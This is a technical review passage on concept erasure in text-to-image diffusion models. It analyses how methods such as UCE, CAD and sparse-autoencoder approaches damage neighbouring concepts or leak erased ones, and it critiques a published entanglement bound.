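Erasing a concept can harm a paired concept that neither resembles it nor is a kind of it. When Amara and colleagues erased "lock", accuracy on "key" fell from 98% to 83% with UCE and to 30% with Receler. The two words often occur together, as do the objects in photographs, so either the text or the pictures could be responsible. *Beyond Text Prompts* warns that methods which use reference pictures of the target may also suppress concepts that share its shape or pose but are unrelated in meaning.

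Two methods can harm different neighbours of the same target. After UCE erased "goat", accuracy on "sheep" fell from 99% to 37%, while "bighorn sheep" stayed at 96%. AdvUnlearn left "sheep" at 95% but cut "ibex" from 46% to 14%. Since the two methods harmed different animals, the damage must depend on which weights a method changes and how, as well as on how the original model stored these animals.

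*EMMA* (2025), another benchmark, gives evidence that concepts similar to the erased one suffer because of the erasure, rather than because they are harder to draw. Outside its explicit-content category, unedited Stable Diffusion did equally well on similar and randomly chosen concepts. After erasure by ESD, UCE, MACE or another method, it did worse on the similar ones. For instance, erasing the bicycle made it hard to preserve the motorbike.

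Some methods try to limit damage by editing only the image region where the target appears. This protects the background, but *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that it doesn't specify which concepts to preserve, so erasure may still damage similar categories.

### Erasing a category often leaves its members

Erasing a broad category can cause the opposite problem, where some concepts that the edit was meant to remove survive. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* with 79 everyday objects in 11 categories. They described each object by size, colour and material, each of which had three possible values or could be left out. That gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total.

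Researchers erased a category such as "vehicle" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then prompted the model for members of that category, with and without attributes. In eight of the 11 categories, CLIP still recognised the category in about 79% to 97% of the pictures, whichever of six erasure methods was used. The methods made the word "vehicle" ineffective, but for prompts naming members such as cars and buses, the recognition rate fell only from 95.7% to between 91.6% and 95.4%.

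This measure slightly overstates how well the members survived. CLIP had to choose among the 11 category names, so a picture of a bus would still count as a vehicle even if the request was for a car. But three other vision-language models, which answered yes-or-no questions about the pictures, gave similar results.

For kitchen and indoor objects, CLIP recognised the category in only 57% to 66% of pictures after the edit, down from 94.5% and 86.0%. "Kitchen" and "indoor" name places rather than kinds of object. A fork isn't a kitchen in the way that a car is a vehicle, so it is odd that erasing these words affected the objects more than erasing the other category names did. One possible reason is that the edits follow associations between words and scenes more than a hierarchy of categories.

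A model can still draw cars after "vehicle" is erased. Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose of the edit. For someone who wants to block all weapons, a model that still draws rifles is unsafe. This is leakage, because the prompt implies the erased concept without naming it. The result for cars suggests that the model can draw a car without using the word "vehicle". It doesn't show whether cars and vehicles share weights, because none of the six methods selected weights by their importance to the category and deleted them.

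### Three effects behind one accuracy figure

Suppose someone erases "couch" from a model and then prompts it for a blue couch and a potted plant. The plant may be missing, distorted, or well drawn but blue. A classifier that detects potted plants will count the missing plant as a failure, but it might accept or reject either of the others. An accuracy figure can therefore combine the loss of a concept, a general loss of image quality, and a change in how the model assigns attributes to objects.

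EraseBench shows that quality can fall while a concept remains recognisable. Amara and colleagues scored pictures of neighbouring concepts with a model trained on human ratings, which gives higher scores to pictures with fewer visible distortions. After they erased "cat", the score fell from 87.7 to 72.4 with UCE, 73.5 with MACE and 74.6 with AdvUnlearn. UCE was no better than the other two on this measure, although it had preserved similar objects much better when measured with CLIP.

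Human ratings showed a similar pattern. Eleven people compared 50 pairs of images, each with one from the original Stable Diffusion and one from a model edited with UCE. They preferred the original model's images for overall quality and for having fewer distortions, but this preference was weaker when they judged which image better matched the label.

When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and listed neighbouring concepts such as "tiger" and "panther" to be preserved, the model drew those neighbours better than without the list, but still with distortions. As the list grew, the model gradually began to draw cats again.

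*EMMA*, however, reports that erasure methods maintained image quality. The two benchmarks may give different results because they measure quality differently and because EraseBench specifically tests neighbouring concepts, where damage is most likely.

In other cases, image quality falls well beyond the neighbours, so much that a high erasure rate means little. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* tests SAeUron, a method that edits activations instead of weights, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. SAeUron removed the target from every picture, but the average CLIP score for general image generation fell from 25.8 to 14.1. On Stable Diffusion 3, ConceptPrune removed the target from 97.8% of pictures, but the score fell from 25.4 to about 15.2.

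The third effect is what Saha and colleagues call attribute leakage, in which an adjective that belongs to the erased object attaches to another one. They used prompts of the form "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant", erased the couch, and checked how often the pictures contained a blue potted plant. Even with the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, CLIP detected the misplaced attribute in 35.0% of pictures. After erasure, the figure ranged from 52.1% with UCE to 61.1% with SPM, a method that adds small adapters to the model. The paper reports this increase, in percentage points, as "17% to 26%".

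The increase is more convincing for colour than for size. CLIP detected a misplaced size in 55.3% of pictures even before erasure, perhaps because it is hard to say what counts as a "large" donut. Colour is easier to judge, and it was misplaced in 20.4% of pictures before erasure and in 45.5% to 50.1% afterwards, depending on the method.

Saha and colleagues also show attention maps in which the word "wooden" applies to a bench before the edit and to a bird after it, so the model draws a wooden bird. The prompt still contains "wooden" after the edit, but the model can no longer draw the bench, so the adjective may attach to whatever object is left. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that benches and birds share components.

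Misplaced attributes could also affect the paper's main measure of preservation. Accuracy on all the concepts the methods were supposed to keep fell from 92.2% to 66.9% with UCE and to between 53% and 58% with the other five methods. UCE's loss is far larger than in the 2024 ImageNette tests. But 63 of the 64 prompts for each object include a size, colour or material. If the prompt is for a red wooden chair and the model generates a blue one, the image may count as a failure even though the model can still generate chairs.

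## Why does changing weights for one concept change another?

Every prompt passes through the same weight matrices, so a change made for one concept also affects others. How much it affects them depends on how similar the concepts' input vectors are and on whether the editor rewrites a matrix or deletes single weights from it.

### Rewriting one matrix

The simplest case is the closed-form edit that UCE makes to a single matrix W when it has no list of concepts to preserve. Let k be the input vector for the target concept, v the output it should produce after the edit, and q the input vector for some other concept. (Here k and q can be inputs to any matrix, not only the keys and queries of an attention layer.) Setting the derivative of UCE's objective to zero gives Δ(kkᵀ + λI) = (v − Wk)kᵀ, where Δ is the change to the matrix, λ is the penalty for changing it and I is the identity matrix.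 The solution is

Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (λ + k·k)

Multiplying Δ by q shows what happens to the other concept:

Δq = (v − Wk)(k·q) / (λ + k·k)

The factor v − Wk is the full shift, the change that would take the target exactly to v.

If k and q both have length 1, k·q is the cosine of the angle between them. With λ = 0.1, the target moves 1/1.1, or 91%, of the full shift. A neighbour at cosine 0.8 moves 73% of the full shift, and an unrelated input at cosine 0.1 moves 9%. Raising the penalty λ doesn't make the edit more selective. With λ = 1, the target moves 50% and the neighbour 40%, so the neighbour still moves 80% as far as the target.

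The formula also suggests why the choice of replacement matters. If v is close to Wk, the full shift is small and every other input moves less. This fits the finding in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that replacing a concept with a close neighbour spares other concepts better than replacing it with an empty prompt, although those experiments retrained the model. The full shift also differs between targets, which may be one reason the damage between two concepts is asymmetric even though k·q is the same in both directions.

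These percentages describe the output of one matrix, not the finished picture. Later layers may cancel a large shift or amplify a small one.

### The cost of protecting a neighbour

An editor can also require that the output for q not change at all. The edit must then satisfy Δk = v − Wk and Δq = 0. For vectors of length 1, the smallest change that does both uses only the part of k at right angles to q:

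Δ = (v − Wk)(k − (k·q)q)ᵀ / (1 − (k·q)²)

This is 1/sin θ times as large as an exact edit that ignores q, where θ is the angle between k and q.

| Cosine between target and neighbour | Shift in an unprotected neighbour (λ = 0.1) | Relative size of an exact edit that protects it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 73% | 1.67 |
| 0.95 | 86% | 3.20 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 7.09 |

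The larger edit can harm a third concept. Suppose the protected neighbour has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the target, and a third concept has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the target but is orthogonal to the neighbour. An exact edit without protection moves the third concept 60% as far as the target. Protecting the neighbour raises this to 167%.

UCE can protect a list of concepts. Gandikota and colleagues replace the general penalty λ‖Δ‖² with a sum that penalises changes to the output for each concept on the list. They show that the general penalty is equivalent to protecting the coordinate axes of the input space, so it penalises changes equally in every direction, whether or not any concept lies there. They warn that with this penalty alone, an edit that makes the model draw more female doctors may also make it draw more female teachers.

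"Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models" (UCE) tested this in 2023 by trying to make Stable Diffusion draw men and women equally often in 35 professions. The average deviation from an even split was 0.67 before editing. TIME, an earlier closed-form method that has only the general penalty, reduced it to 0.44. Adding the list of protected concepts to TIME reduced it to 0.31, and UCE's full procedure reduced it to 0.22.

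Protection works less well as the number of edits grows. In another 2023 experiment, Gandikota and colleagues erased some of 1,000 artists from Stable Diffusion and tried to protect the rest. The CLIP score on COCO captions was 31.32 before editing and 30.08 after 100 erasures, but only 21.06 after 500. By then, FID had risen from about 14 to 72. They suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to generate good images.

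Another possible explanation is that concepts share a limited number of directions in the text vectors. Each text vector in the first Stable Diffusion models has 768 numbers, so at most 768 such vectors can be linearly independent. If an edit gives 500 artists' names the same output as "art", the differences between those names no longer affect the output. The edit could therefore remove the effect of up to 499 of the 768 directions, and ordinary words depend on those same directions.

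In 2023, Basu and colleagues used the formula with the general penalty to edit Stable Diffusion's text encoder. They changed the output matrix of the first self-attention layer, which causal tracing had identified. For Van Gogh, k is the vector that reaches this matrix from the last token of his name, and v is the output for a substitute such as "painting". In the examples they show, removing Van Gogh's style did not harm Monet's. If the formula is a good guide, the vectors for the two names have a small dot product at that point. That is plausible so early in the encoder, where a token's vector contains little information from its context. In 2024, Basu and colleagues made closed-form edits to the key and value matrices of the few cross-attention layers that LocoGen had identified. Editing fewer layers limits how many matrices change, but within each edited matrix, the outputs for similar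 inputs still change together.

How similar the inputs are depends on the text encoder. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* reports that nine of ten tested concepts occupy overlapping regions in SD-XL's CLIP text vectors, but it found no measurable overlap for any of five targets in FLUX's T5 encoder. An edit that acts directly on T5's vectors might therefore interfere less with other concepts, although the concepts' activations can still overlap inside the denoising network.

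### Deleting weights

CAD's linear model gives a similar estimate for deletion. Suppose S_A is the set of weights selected for concept A. Zeroing them should lower J, the measure of how strongly the model generates a concept, for another concept B by about

Σ α_{B,i}, summed over the weights i in S_A

A weight-level measure of entanglement is the sum of B's attribution scores over A's weights, divided by the sum of all B's scores. It gives the share of B that the model should lose when someone erases A.

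This measure is inferred from the formula Nguyen and colleagues use to score weights. They leave the entanglement of knowledge in the weights to future work, and a search found no one who has measured it.

A toy model with four weights shows how the measure would work:

| Weight | Score for parachute | Score for church |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 18 | 22 |

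The two most important weights for the parachute are 1 and 2. Deleting them removes 17 of the parachute's 18 points and 8 of the church's 22, or 36%. The two most important weights for the church are 2 and 3, and deleting them removes 9 of the parachute's 18 points, or 50%. The two sets share one weight, but erasing the church harms the parachute more than erasing the parachute harms the church, and counting shared weights would not reveal this difference.

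The measurement should take little extra computation, because CAD already needs a set of scores for each concept it erases. Scores for the ten ImageNette classes would give predictions for all 90 ordered pairs, which researchers could compare with the accuracy of each class after each edit. A good match would suggest that the 7-point average loss in Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes from weights that serve several classes.

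The measure would have some of CAD's weaknesses. Nguyen and colleagues checked the formula only on random deletions, and a change in J is not the same as a change in accuracy. Positive and negative scores can also cancel, so the total might be near zero even when the picture changes a lot.

The closest published measurements are counts of the components two concepts share. Li and colleagues selected the most responsive linear modules for each of 40 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared the selections by Jaccard similarity, the number of modules in both sets divided by the number in either. Building concepts overlapped noticeably with one another, while overlap within the other categories varied. Some pairs from different categories reached 0.71, the value for two sets of six modules that share five.

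This is weak evidence of entanglement between weights. Li and colleagues chose only six of the model's 264 modules for the parachute, but those six contain 11 million parameters, so two concepts could use the same module and depend on different weights within it. The selection also varies with the random seeds. With 20 seeds, the set for the parachute had an average similarity of 0.45 to the set chosen with 60 seeds. Even with 50 seeds, the similarity ranged from 0.67 to 1, so the highest overlap between different concepts is within the range for a single concept.

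Mansi and colleagues give a neuron-level example from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The prompts "cat" and "cat on a table" share seven selected neurons, while another 17 are selected only for "cat" and 20 only for "cat on a table". Both prompts ask for a cat, so it is odd that they share fewer than a third of the neurons selected for "cat". Either the model draws the two cats rather differently, or the selection depends heavily on the wording of the prompt.

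### The type of layer matters

Nguyen and colleagues also ran CAD separately on four types of layer in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The figures are averages over the ten ImageNette classes, which all start at 78.2%.

| Layers from which CAD deleted weights | Accuracy on the target | Accuracy on the other nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| Self-attention | 5.3% | 58.0% |
| Cross-attention | 25.4% | 42.3% |
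| Residual | 19.0% | 20.9% |

They conclude that parameters outside the feed-forward layers are highly entangled. In the residual layers, the deletions were hardly selective. Removing the weights chosen for the golf ball left the golf ball at 35.2% and cut the other classes to an average of 5.9%, so the edit damaged the golf ball less than the concepts it was supposed to preserve.

The comparison doesn't include the number of weights CAD deleted from each type of layer, so some of the difference may come from deleting more weights in one type than in the other. That can't easily explain the whole pattern, though. Deleting fewer cross-attention weights would probably have preserved more of the other classes, but it would also have left more of the target, and the cross-attention edit already left far more of the target than the feed-forward edit did.

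One possible reason for the advantage of feed-forward layers is the non-linear function between their two matrices. For a given picture, it can leave many of the second matrix's inputs near zero, so the weights that multiply those inputs have little effect. Weights in convolutions and attention matrices usually receive substantial inputs whatever the picture shows.

In contrast to the cross-attention result, UCE removed almost all of the target without harming the other classes, although it rewrites key and value matrices in the same layers. These ten classes therefore seem to be separable in the cross-attention layers, but not by deleting individual weights.

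Suppose a weight matrix has one row, W = (3, 1), and the inputs for two concepts are k = (1, 1) and q = (1, −1). The dot product of k and q is zero, so a closed-form edit for one concept doesn't affect the other.

| | Output for k | Output for q |
|---|---|---|
| Original matrix, (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| First weight deleted, (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| Closed-form edit that sends k to 0 with λ = 0, (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |

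The closed-form edit changes both weights, but it removes the first concept completely and leaves the second unchanged. Deleting the larger weight changes only one number in the matrix but shifts both outputs by 3. The two concepts have completely separate directions but share both weights, so whether they count as entangled depends on whether the editor works with directions or weights.

### More features than neurons

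Concepts may share weights because the network has to represent more properties, or features, than it has neurons. Fur and a curved edge are examples of features. If each neuron represented one feature, a layer with 1,280 neurons could represent only 1,280 features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature a direction, which is a particular combination of activations across many neurons.

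In a space of 1,280 dimensions, only 1,280 directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly so. Two directions chosen at random typically have a cosine of about 0.03, positive or negative. The resulting interference between features is small as long as only a few are active at once.

Three features can fit into two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart, for example

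A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, adds up the results and treats a negative total as zero. If only A is active, the total is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so the layer detects only A. It detects B or C in the same way when either is active alone. But if B and C are active together, the total for each is only 0.5.

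Deleting the first neuron removes A completely and weakens B and C to 0.75. Deleting the second leaves A intact but makes B and C identical. Neither neuron represents only one feature, so deleting a neuron can't remove one feature without affecting others.

*OrthoEraser* (2026) proposes that superposition causes much of the collateral damage in concept erasure, because a sensitive concept's direction is rarely at right angles to those of all harmless concepts. Its method temporarily switches off the sensitive concept's neurons and measures which other activations shift to find the features most at risk of damage.

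Superposition is probably not the whole explanation. It could cause interference between any two features whose directions happen to be close, such as a parachute and a church, but most of the damage researchers have measured affects related concepts. Changing the weights for cats may also damage dogs because the model uses the same feature to draw both, which would happen even if the network had enough neurons to represent every feature separately.

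### Finding features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to break activations down into such features. For an activation vector x, a common version computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

where TopK keeps the largest k numbers and sets the rest to zero. The list z is much longer than x but has few non-zero entries. Training adjusts the weights W_enc and W_dec and the offset b so that the reconstruction x̂ is as close as possible to x. Each entry of z then measures how active one feature is, and the matching column of W_dec gives the feature's direction.

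*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) used this method to erase concepts without changing the diffusion model's weights. The model was a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 objects and 50 styles. Cywiński and Deja trained one autoencoder on activations from a block they had found important for objects, and another on activations from a block important for styles. They collected these activations from 81,600 prompts at all 50 denoising steps.

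The features for a concept are found by taking each feature's share of the total activation on prompts with the concept and subtracting its share on prompts without it. A feature that accounts for 5% of the activation on cartoon prompts and 0.2% on other prompts gets a score of 0.048, while one that accounts for 5% on both sets of prompts gets zero. Most features score close to zero for any concept, and only a few score highly.

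During generation, SAeUron multiplies the selected features by a negative number whenever they are more active than average. This pushes the activation in the opposite direction instead of only switching the features off. SAeUron leaves the other features unchanged and adds back the part of the activation that the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct.

How selectively suppressing a concept's features removes that concept seems to depend on the setting. When Li and colleagues used SAeUron to erase Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, five unrelated objects also disappeared from every picture. With their own method, the objects were missing from only 3% of pictures. Li and colleagues were testing a competing method, though, and an autoencoder made for UnlearnCanvas may not transfer well to other prompts and another model. Still, even when a concept has only a few known features, suppressing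 them evidently isn't always harmless.

Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one autoencoder on activations from four attention blocks of SD-XL across all 50 denoising steps. It has 10,240 features, eight times the 1,280 numbers in each activation vector, and uses at most 20 at a time. They selected ten features per block for each concept. For nudity, these were enough to cut the number of images NudeNet flagged from 59 to 1 on a set of 142 prompts.

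By this measure nudity is compact, since its ten features are about 0.1% of the dictionary. But each feature's direction is a list of 1,280 numbers, and the weights that produce those numbers also produce the directions of other features. A concept can therefore use few features and still share weights with other concepts. Deleting a few of those weights removes a small piece of many features.

Several concepts can also share a feature. In the middle block, feature 6223 is among the ten selected for the cat, the dog and the horse. It is active mainly on the animal's body, whatever the species or pose, and is 10 to 100 times weaker for the other concepts tested. Lei and Yao point out that suppressing it can affect all three animals. Unlike in the matrix with two weights, working with directions doesn't separate these concepts, because they share the same direction.

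Erasing concepts with the same autoencoder can also misplace attributes, as other kinds of erasure do. When Lei and Yao erased a green truck, the truck disappeared but the green spread into the background. Suppressing a horse or a motorcycle sometimes produced a person with a similar outline, perhaps because the rough layout forms early in denoising and persists after the object changes.

Styles were much less compact than objects. For cyberpunk, Monet, ukiyo-e, Van Gogh and watercolour, increasing the number of features per block from 10 to 50 generally weakened the style but did not fully remove it. The style faded more on the prompts that Lei and Yao had used to select the features, so part of the difficulty is finding the right features for new prompts.

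The features selected for a concept also vary with the random seed. Across eight objects, changing the seed gave sets with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.525, or about seven features in common out of ten. The most important features also change during denoising. In the first of the four blocks, the overlap between the top five features at the initial step and the top five at later steps falls from 0.75 to 0.49. Since the diffusion model uses the same weights at every step, deleting a weight can affect a different mixture of features early in denoising than it does late.

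Newer methods try to make the features more specific. *SAEmnesia* (2025) argues that SAeUron can spread one concept over several features, and it uses labelled concepts during training to concentrate each one in fewer. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) trains the autoencoder to give different concepts different patterns of active features. These methods may make erasure more precise, but they also make separate features weaker evidence that the diffusion model itself separates the concepts, because some of the separation comes from how the autoencoder was trained. The autoencoder also leaves some of the activations unexplained. Lei and Yao's explains about 60% of the variance in what the four blocks add to the image representation, and the remaining 40% could contain further traces of a concept.

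## Does overlap between concepts limit how cleanly one can be removed?

An edit that erases horses from a diffusion model may also damage its images of donkeys, or horses may return when a prompt mentions a jockey at a racetrack without naming a horse. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang and colleagues argue that both failures occur because horses and donkeys produce overlapping activations, so an edit that stops every horse must also disturb donkeys. They offer a theorem that sets a minimum for this disturbance under any method, and they tested 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The tests show that current methods face this trade-off. The theorem is weaker evidence that every method must, because its proof assumes much of its conclusion.

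### Measuring overlap

The measure starts from the output of one cross-attention layer in the middle of the UNet, at step 25 of 50. Averaging this output over image positions gives one vector per prompt. A concept's activation region is the set of vectors from all prompts whose pictures show the concept. These are separate points with no volume, so the definition surrounds each of them with a ball of radius ρ. The entanglement coefficient κ is the share of the target's enlarged region that the enlarged regions of other concepts also cover:

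κ = vol(target region ∩ all other regions) / vol(target region)

It is 0 if the target has its region to itself and 1 if other concepts cover all of it.

Volumes in a space of this size are impractical to compute, so Wang and colleagues estimate κ by counting activations. They ran 50 prompts per concept, using the same templates for every concept and changing only the name. For each target, they started with ten related concepts and kept as neighbours those whose average activations were closest to the target's. The estimate is the share of the target's activations that lie within a distance ρ of at least one neighbour's activation, where ρ is the median distance between two of the target's own activations.

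This gave 0.89 for the dog, 0.82 for the bear, 0.81 for the horse, 0.77 for the cat and 0.27 for the castle. The castle has six neighbours, including the fortress and the palace, but each covers only 5% to 12% of its activations, whereas the mare alone covers 78% of the horse's. The ranking of the five targets stays similar at other layers and steps, but the values change. The castle's value ranges from 0 to 0.39 across six layers and is 0.77 at step 10.

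The estimate counts points rather than measuring volume, so it treats two activations half a radius apart as fully overlapping. But in 1,280 dimensions, the balls around them share almost none of their volume, because nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. The estimate can therefore be far larger than κ, although the paper describes it as a lower bound. It is more useful as a measure of how many of a target's activations have a close neighbour.

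### The bound and its proof

The theorem relates an edit's robustness, ε, to its preservation error, γ. An edit is ε-robust if, for every prompt, the probability that the picture shows the target is at most ε. The preservation error is the average distance the edit moves the activations of prompts for other concepts, with each concept counting equally.

Wang and colleagues make two assumptions:

- **Smoothness.** If two activations are a distance d apart, the probability that the picture shows a given concept differs by at most L × d, where L is a constant. This holds between prompts and between the original and edited models.
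- **Minimum displacement.** A robust edit moves every activation in the target's region by at least some distance Δ.

The result is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

With κ = 0.81 for the horse, ε = 0.05 and L = 0.174, the edit must move the activations of other concepts by at least 4.4 on average. The minimum for the castle is 1.5. If κ is above zero, ε and γ can't both be zero, so an edit can't erase one concept perfectly and also preserve the others perfectly.

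The proof has four steps:

1. A prompt in the horse region produces a horse before the edit and does so with probability at most ε afterwards. The probability has fallen by at least 1 − ε, so by smoothness the edit has moved the activation by at least (1 − ε)/L.
2. Some prompts for other concepts have activations inside the horse's enlarged region. The proof takes the edit to move these at least as far.
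3. At least a share κ of all prompts for other concepts fall in this overlap. This is a third assumption, which the appendix calls mass-volume regularity.
4. Multiplying the share by the distance gives the bound.

### Whose share is it?

The third step is hard to accept, because κ is a share of the target's region and the proof needs a share of other concepts' prompts. The experiments on the five main targets use 65 concepts, and five of the 64 besides the dog are its neighbours. If every prompt for those five fell in the dog's region and no prompts for the other 59 did, the share would be 5/64, or about 0.08, whereas κ for the dog is 0.89. Using 0.08 in the formula lowers the minimum for the dog from 4.9 to 0.4.

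Averaging only over neighbours would remove this dilution, but κ would still not measure how much of a neighbour's region lies in the overlap. If the target's region lay inside a neighbour's region ten times its size, κ would be 1, even though only about a tenth of the neighbour's prompts would fall in the overlap.

### What the displacement assumption contains

For prompts that reliably produce a horse, the minimum-displacement assumption is redundant because smoothness already implies that the edit moves their activations. The assumption matters in the second step of the proof, which extends it to everything within ρ of the horse region. A donkey prompt produces no horse before or after the edit, so robust erasure doesn't require its activation to move. The paper justifies the extension by the continuity of the displacement, but continuity alone doesn't imply a minimum displacement throughout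 that larger region.

A toy model with one prompt for a horse and one for a donkey shows why. Each activation is a single number. Let L be 0.1 and ρ be 20.

| Prompt | Activation before | Picture before | Activation after | Picture after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 0 | horse | 10 | donkey |
| donkey | 10 | donkey | 10 | donkey |

The enlarged regions run from −20 to 20 and from −10 to 30, so κ is 0.75 and the bound requires γ to be at least 7.5. But the edit removes every horse without moving the donkey, so γ is 0. Both assumptions hold as stated, and so does mass-volume regularity. The displacement can even fall smoothly from 10 at the horse to 0 at the donkey. The theorem holds only if we also assume that the edit moves whatever lies near the target, which is the disturbance it was meant to prove. Similarly, in a single matrix, the closed-form edit that protects a neighbour can leave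 the neighbour's output unchanged at any cosine below 1.

*Semantic Surgery* (2025), which erases a concept by subtracting a vector from the prompt's text representation, also assumes smoothness but reaches an optimistic result, an upper limit on how much of the concept remains. Its proof assumes that the subtraction leaves almost the same representation as a prompt written without the concept. The two results differ largely because this theorem assumes that concepts separate well, while the other theorem assumes that edits spill over, so measurements are needed to choose between them.

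Existing edits do affect related concepts. When Wang and colleagues erased the horse from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six methods, each method moved neighbours (pony, donkey and deer) further than controls (castle and car). TRUST, the method of Mansi and colleagues, moved horse activations by 15.8 on average, neighbours by 8.8 and controls by 3.1. This supports the second step for these methods, but doesn't rule out a better method that affects neighbours less.

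An activation can also move a long way without changing the picture, because smoothness only sets an upper limit on how much the picture changes for a given displacement. Of the five main targets, ESD moved the activations of neighbouring concepts furthest when it erased the dog, yet it also preserved those concepts best in that case, at 93.5% of their original accuracy.

The direction in which activations move also matters. In a small pilot in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), researchers pushed activations in a direction they had selected for cats. On dog prompts, this removed the dog and produced a cat, while a random push of the same strength did neither. On truck prompts, the two pushes damaged the truck equally.

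### Thirteen methods

The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. For each target, Wang and colleagues generated pictures from four kinds of prompt: direct prompts that name the target, prompts that name a neighbour, prompts that name a control such as a cactus, and indirect prompts that test for leakage. The indirect prompts leave out the target's name but use words that often accompany it in captions from LAION, a large collection of web images with text. For the horse these words include "jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack", and for the castle "moat" and "drawbridge".

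CLIP then assigned each picture the best label from the 65 concepts. The table gives averages over the five main targets for six of the 13 methods. Preservation is the edited model's accuracy as a share of the unedited model's.

| Method | Direct prompts that no longer give the target | Neighbours preserved | Controls preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPE | 99.6% | 71.9% | 99.6% |
| STEREO | 98.5% | 18.0% | 70.8% |
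| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4% | 98.0% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 85.1% | 98.7% |
| ESD | 80.7% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6% | 99.3% |

The paper's summary gives STEREO 99.8% for erasure, but its results for the individual targets average 98.5%.

None of the 13 methods averaged both above 90% on erasure and above 80% on neighbour preservation. STEREO, the extreme case, searches for prompt vectors that bring the target back, then trains the model to suppress all the directions they span. SEOT alters the prompt's text vectors during generation without changing the model's weights, which spares neighbours but erases the target less completely. TRUST and CPE come closest to doing both well. TRUST trains only the neurons it links to the target, and CPE adds small trained gates with a penalty for changing other concepts.

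Leakage follows a similar pattern. The unedited model produced the target from 58.7% of indirect prompts, and this fell to 3.5% with STEREO, 10.5% with UCE and 24.5% with SEOT. These are averages, and the rates varied widely between targets. Before any edit, the indirect prompts produced a cat 96% of the time but a castle only 9.5% of the time. SEOT did not reduce leakage for dogs, which appeared in 27% of the pictures from indirect prompts before the edit and 30% after it.

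Wang and colleagues suggest that leakage occurs because text encoders often treat a prompt as a loose collection of words, so "jockey" and "saddle" together can have much the same effect as "horse". An edit tied to the word "horse" does not block such prompts, and blocking them means suppressing contexts that other animals share.

Saha and colleagues found the same tension when they measured distance from the target in CLIP's text vectors. They tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that the variants furthest from the target were the most likely to survive, while the other concepts closest to it suffered most. For example, the models still drew red birds after "bird" was erased, but could no longer draw a blue chair after "blue couch" was erased. The effect of these edits seems to fade with distance, so an edit that affects every variant of the target will also affect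 some neighbouring concepts.

Current methods may still be able to improve the compromise between removing a concept and preserving others. Upman and colleagues compared their method, CARE, with an earlier one called AdaVD. When they erased Snoopy, CARE removed more of the target and changed all five of the other concepts less. For Mickey Mouse, the FID between original and edited pictures was 4.43 with CARE and 5.72 with AdaVD. The gain was less clear when they erased Snoopy and Mickey together, because CARE then removed less of Mickey. Outside image generation, *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) describes a method that first removes the unwanted material and then restores performance on the most closely related examples. The method did better than earlier ones at both tasks.

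### Does more overlap mean more damage?

The five main targets are four animals and a castle, so any trend among them could reflect a difference between animals and buildings. Wang and colleagues therefore added five targets and tested them with STEREO, ESD, SalUn and EraseDiff, which all retrain the model. The table shows how well neighbouring concepts were preserved when each of the ten targets was removed. For the five main targets, the last column is calculated from the published results.

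| Target | Estimated κ | STEREO | ESD | Average of the four methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0% | 83.0% | 67.5% |
| Snake | 0.37 | 25.1% | 81.3% | 65.0% |
| Fish | 0.52 | 23.2% | 79.2% | 62.0% |
| Tree | 0.63 | 26.6% | 82.4% | 61.7% |
| Butterfly | 0.66 | 19.2% | 78.1% | 61.3% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6% | 87.4% | 63.5% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7% | 81.1% | 52.9% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8% | 58.0% | 45.6% |
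| Car | 0.83 | 16.0% | 73.8% | 58.8% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8% | 93.5% | 58.4% |

Across the ten targets, the rank correlation between κ and average preservation across the four methods is −0.83, where −1 would mean that preservation always fell as κ rose. The correlation is −0.81 for STEREO alone, but only −0.15 for ESD. Greater overlap seems to go with greater damage, mainly when the method erases aggressively.

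Ten targets is a small sample, and the methods didn't erase them equally well. ESD stopped 97.9% of direct prompts from producing a snake but only 39.7% from producing a tree. It might have harmed the tree's neighbouring concepts more if it had erased the tree as thoroughly as the snake.

Dogs and castles also differ in many ways besides κ. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports a better-controlled comparison that kept the data and three unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. Models with less entangled representations consistently forgot more for the same loss of performance elsewhere. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), researchers instead varied which examples a model had to forget, and found unlearning harder when those examples lay closer to the ones it had to keep. Neither result depends on Wang and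 colleagues' theorem.

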